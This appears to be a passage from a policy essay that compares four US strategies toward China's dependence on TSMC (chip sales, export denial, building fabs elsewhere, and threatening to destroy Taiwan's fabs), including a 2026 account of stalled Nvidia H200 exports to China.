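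Thompson expects that Huawei would choose TSMC if it could, because TSMC's lead over SMIC will keep growing, even if Huawei's founder has told Xi that the company doesn't need outside chipmakers. Every order that moved to TSMC would make SMIC's progress less urgent. Selling Nvidia chips to China would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, which Huawei is trying to replace.

In theory, the plan improves all three terms. L rises because China has more to lose, V falls because China can buy what it would otherwise have to capture, and r falls because Chinese AI is less far behind. Thompson admits that the plan would "unleash" Chinese AI and finds parts of it dangerous.

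The rise in L is smaller than it looks, though, because a war would deprive China only of the future deliveries it had expected to receive. Chips that Nvidia has already delivered would keep working. Washington changed what Nvidia could sell to China at least five times between 2022 and 2025. If a lasting supply would add 20 to L, but Chinese leaders saw a 30% chance of it lasting in peacetime, their expected loss from a war would rise by only 6.

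The sums are also modest for an economy of China's size. If an H200 costs about $30,000, buying 3 million a year would cost $90 billion, or less than half a percent of China's GDP. The chips may be worth more to China than it pays for them, but probably not enough to determine whether it goes to war.

TSMC also has no spare advanced capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that cloud companies had told him chips from TSMC were their bottleneck, according to Stratechery. Until its new investment produces many more chips in 2028 and 2029, TSMC would have to take most of the wafers for Huawei from Nvidia, Apple and other American customers.

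China's leaders would also see that the bargain is meant to make China more dependent on Taiwan. Thompson says so openly, and proposes to do it by "cutting SMIC and China's other foundries off at the knees". Xi has long wanted China to rely less on foreign technology, so he is unlikely to accept this willingly. Thompson's best reply is that Chinese companies will buy the better chip whatever officials say about self-reliance.

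Nvidia sales could begin within months. Dependence on TSMC itself would take longer to develop, because Huawei would have to redesign its chips for TSMC's processes, which usually takes years.

### What became of the H200

The H200 was the most powerful AI chip that Washington had approved for China. After President Trump decided to allow sales, the US government began reviewing export applications one by one in January. The ten approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China went to the United States first, where they incurred a 25% tariff.

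The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. The United States is thought to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of each allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

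By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

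At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia or its partners still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, so the size of the stockpile is uncertain. If the 600,000 figure is roughly right, Beijing has, during a shortage, left idle computing power equal to about two-thirds of what Huawei will produce in 2026.

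Beijing is probably turning away Nvidia chips to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese designers, even though it knows China is short of chips. The commerce ministry's proposal to keep Chinese designers out of foreign foundries fits that explanation. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. McGuire's only other explanation was that Beijing didn't realise how severe the shortage was. A negotiating tactic was plausible then, but Beijing has since been offered a much better chip and has turned most of the supply away.

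Thompson was therefore right that Chinese companies would want the chips, but the government decides what they can import. Its decision also bears on the spoiler motive. Leaders who thought they were about to lose a decisive AI race would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of good chips in a warehouse, so r is probably low.

Thompson's bargain is still possible in principle. Beijing might accept it if Huawei's production stalled or American AI made a startling advance. But Washington would also have to change its policy, because its November rule on remote access makes it harder for Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips even abroad.

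### Denying China both chips and tools

Supporters of denial want to preserve America's lead in AI. McGuire argues that computing power is the only important input to AI in which the United States is clearly ahead, and that China is equal or better in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that selling H200s to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

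McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, since Huawei would pass that amount in 2028 if it doubled production every year. The H200s would also have cut the American lead in computing power from about 9:1 to a little over 5:1.

The same 3 million chips would matter much less in a long war. In the earlier example of a long stoppage, where Huawei's output doubles every year, they would let China pass the American installed base less than two months sooner.

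Thompson and McGuire agree about controls on tools but disagree about controls on chips. A ban on chips lowers L, China's loss if TSMC were destroyed. A ban on tools keeps L higher for longer, because SMIC takes longer to replace the Taiwanese chips that China can still buy. Both bans keep V high, and a ban on chips may also raise r by leaving China further behind.

Thompson bases his reply to Amodei on that last effect. China could end an American monopoly on AI by destroying factories on a nearby island, whereas no rival could have ended the American nuclear monopoly that way.

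This is the strongest objection to denial, but an attack for this reason alone is very unlikely, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes it look even less likely. The lead that denial protects would also be worth most if AI proved decisive. But that lead is only months, despite America's enormous advantage in computing power, so denying China more chips may gain less time than supporters of denial hope.

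A ban on chips takes effect at once, while controls on chipmaking tools take longer because Chinese fabs already own many foreign machines. The tool controls will also weaken when Chinese lithography and inspection tools catch up, probably in the 2030s. Neither policy reduces what the United States would lose if TSMC stopped production, so American companies would have to use the time gained to find other suppliers.

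### Building fabs and packaging plants elsewhere

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making high-end AI chips in the United States to "sidestep geopolitical risks in Taiwan". This would weaken the spoiler motive by reducing R, the damage to rivals' AI. It would barely change L or V, because China couldn't count on buying from the new American fabs.

It is also the only one of the four policies that would do much for American AI developers if an attack happened anyway. The same plants would help after an earthquake.

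The most serious objection is that the United States might then care less about defending Taiwan. Thompson thinks there is some truth in Trump's complaint that Taiwan uses TSMC as leverage to secure American protection. Taiwan's government also stops the company from taking its newest processes abroad. In the earlier invented example, R was 120, r was 0.3, and China would lose 400 if the United States intervened. If new fabs halved R, the spoiler motive would fall by 18. But that reduction would be cancelled if China's leaders came to think American intervention was 4.5 percentage points less likely.

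The chance might not fall by that much, since earlier presidents protected Taiwan without needing its chips. Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950, and Clinton sent two carrier groups to the region in the 1990s.

Dependence on TSMC could also make American presidents more cautious. In a blockade, or the forced sale of TSMC that Collins and Erickson imagine, China could offer to keep supplying chips if Washington accepted its terms. An American government with another source of chips could refuse for longer. New fabs might therefore make American support less likely in an invasion but firmer in a blockade, and the overall effect on deterrence is probably small.

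Thompson doubts that companies will pay for the plants as insurance against a war that may never happen, and expects them to support Intel or Samsung only because TSMC can't make enough chips. Thompson suggests that the US government instead subsidise Nvidia chips made at Intel. If Nvidia refused, the government would order Intel's own AI chips in bulk and let companies train open-source models on them for free. Thompson also wants subsidies for older kinds of chips, since no company has a commercial reason to build fabs for them in America while TSMC supplies the chips cheaply.

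American production is Thompson's long-term aim too. Thompson calls China's dependence on Taiwan "the price that needs to be paid in the meantime".

That period will last at least until 2028 or 2029, and real independence will take much longer. Packaging plants should come first, because packaging is probably the tighter limit. Chinese leaders who wanted to slow American AI would have a reason to attack before the plants were ready, but few of them seem to want this enough to attack, so building is probably still safer than waiting.

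### Threatening to destroy the fabs

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, two American scholars of strategy, think China could probably take Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst told them that China aims to win within 14 hours and expects the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) therefore proposes deterrence by punishment, which means ensuring that China would lose more than it gained by taking Taiwan, instead of trying to prevent a Chinese victory.

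McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades. Because Chinese leaders might doubt that Taiwan would wreck its most valuable company, they suggest an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed. The United States would prepare to evacuate TSMC's engineers. Taiwan could also aim missiles at SMIC's plant in Shanghai, and America's allies could prepare to stop selling chips to China. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron mines in the Second World War to deter a German invasion.

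Threatening to destroy TSMC's plants would remove most of China's small incentive to invade to capture them, and carrying out the threat would prolong China's loss of Taiwanese chips. But the threat would deter China less as it came to need those chips less. McKinney and Harris supported their case for the threat with an estimate that China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, and that share has since risen. Their later study, *Deterrence Gap* (2024), argues that deterrents lose force over time and that Taiwan needs several that reinforce one another.

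There is a worse problem if China also wants to slow American AI. Destroying the fabs would do this for it. In the earlier invented example, where destroying the fabs doubles the chip losses that an invasion causes anyway, the threat changes China's gain from invading like this:

| | Before China builds up its chip industry | After |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't care about American AI | −20 | −7 |
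| China cares moderately about American AI | 0 | +11 |

If China doesn't care about American AI, the threat of losing TSMC deters it from invading, though less each year. If China cares moderately (r is 0.5 before and 0.3 after), the threat has no effect at first and later makes an invasion more attractive. Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that the first case is closer to the truth, but even then the threat is a weak deterrent that will get weaker.

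The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes three other objections. First, it says China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agricultural, and would attack only after accepting the economic costs. Second, talk of destroying the fabs helps Chinese propaganda. In March 2023, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of secretly forming a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Third, as McCallion also points out, the United States could stop a captured fab by withholding supplies.

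McKinney and Harris anticipated the first objection and replied that China's leaders also care about growth and stability at home, so the United States shouldn't assume they would ignore the harm a war would do. This is reasonable, but it supports economic penalties in general, most of which don't require Taiwan to destroy anything. CFR's third objection is harder to answer. Destroying the fabs would prevent foreign companies from restarting them if China later withdrew or agreed to terms, whereas idle fabs could run again once supplies resumed.

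The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and argues that a chip embargo on China would work better than destroying the fabs. But to deter an invasion, the embargo would have to remain a threat, because China would have less to lose if it were already in force. The plan to destroy the fabs also doesn't address a blockade, because only an invasion would trigger it. Extending it to a blockade would mean destroying the fabs in a crisis that might end peacefully.

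Taiwan could announce the threat in a day, but it would take much longer to build an automatic mechanism that China believed in and that couldn't go off by mistake.

The better half of McKinney and Harris's proposal is for Washington to reassure Beijing that it won't support Taiwanese independence, while still opposing any use of force. They argue that as Taiwan has drifted away from China, Beijing has had more to lose by holding back, and that reassurance would reduce that loss. Because Taiwan's political status matters far more to Beijing than the island's chips, even modestly successful reassurance could reduce the danger of war more than any threat to TSMC would.

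### Comparing the policies

| Policy | Capture motive | China's destruction cost | Spoiler motive | Time to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips and reopen TSMC, but tighten tool controls | Falls slightly | Rises if China trusts the supply | Falls | Months for Nvidia chips, years for Huawei's; needs Beijing's consent |
| Deny chips and tools | Rises slightly | Falls for AI chips, stays higher for others | May rise | Immediate for chips, slower for tools; weakens in the 2030s |
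| Build fabs and packaging elsewhere | Little change | Little change | Falls | From about 2028, with packaging first |
| Threaten to destroy the fabs | Falls close to zero | Rises, but less each year | An invasion would also destroy rivals' supply | Quick to announce, slow to make credible |

Building chip capacity outside Taiwan has the strongest case because it doesn't need Beijing's cooperation and is useful whether or not China is deterred. Its main risk is a weaker American commitment to Taiwan, but Washington can reduce that risk through other means, such as arms sales and military deployments.

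Controls on chipmaking tools go well with keeping China dependent on TSMC, and they would restrain China more if they also covered tools for older chips, where most of its remaining dependence lies. It may be too late for that to achieve much, because China already has large fabs for these chips and is starting to build some of the tools itself.

Whether the United States sells Nvidia's chips to China matters less than the debate over it suggests. Large sales would help Chinese AI in peacetime, but they would add little to what China would lose by attacking Taiwan, and Beijing has blocked most of them anyway.

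The United States has more to lose by cutting off Taiwan's ordinary trade with China. If the licence rules that led TSMC to halt some Chinese orders in November spread to phone processors, China would lose part of the dependence on TSMC that still restrains it, and its AI would be little affected. The United States could easily prevent this by granting those licences readily.
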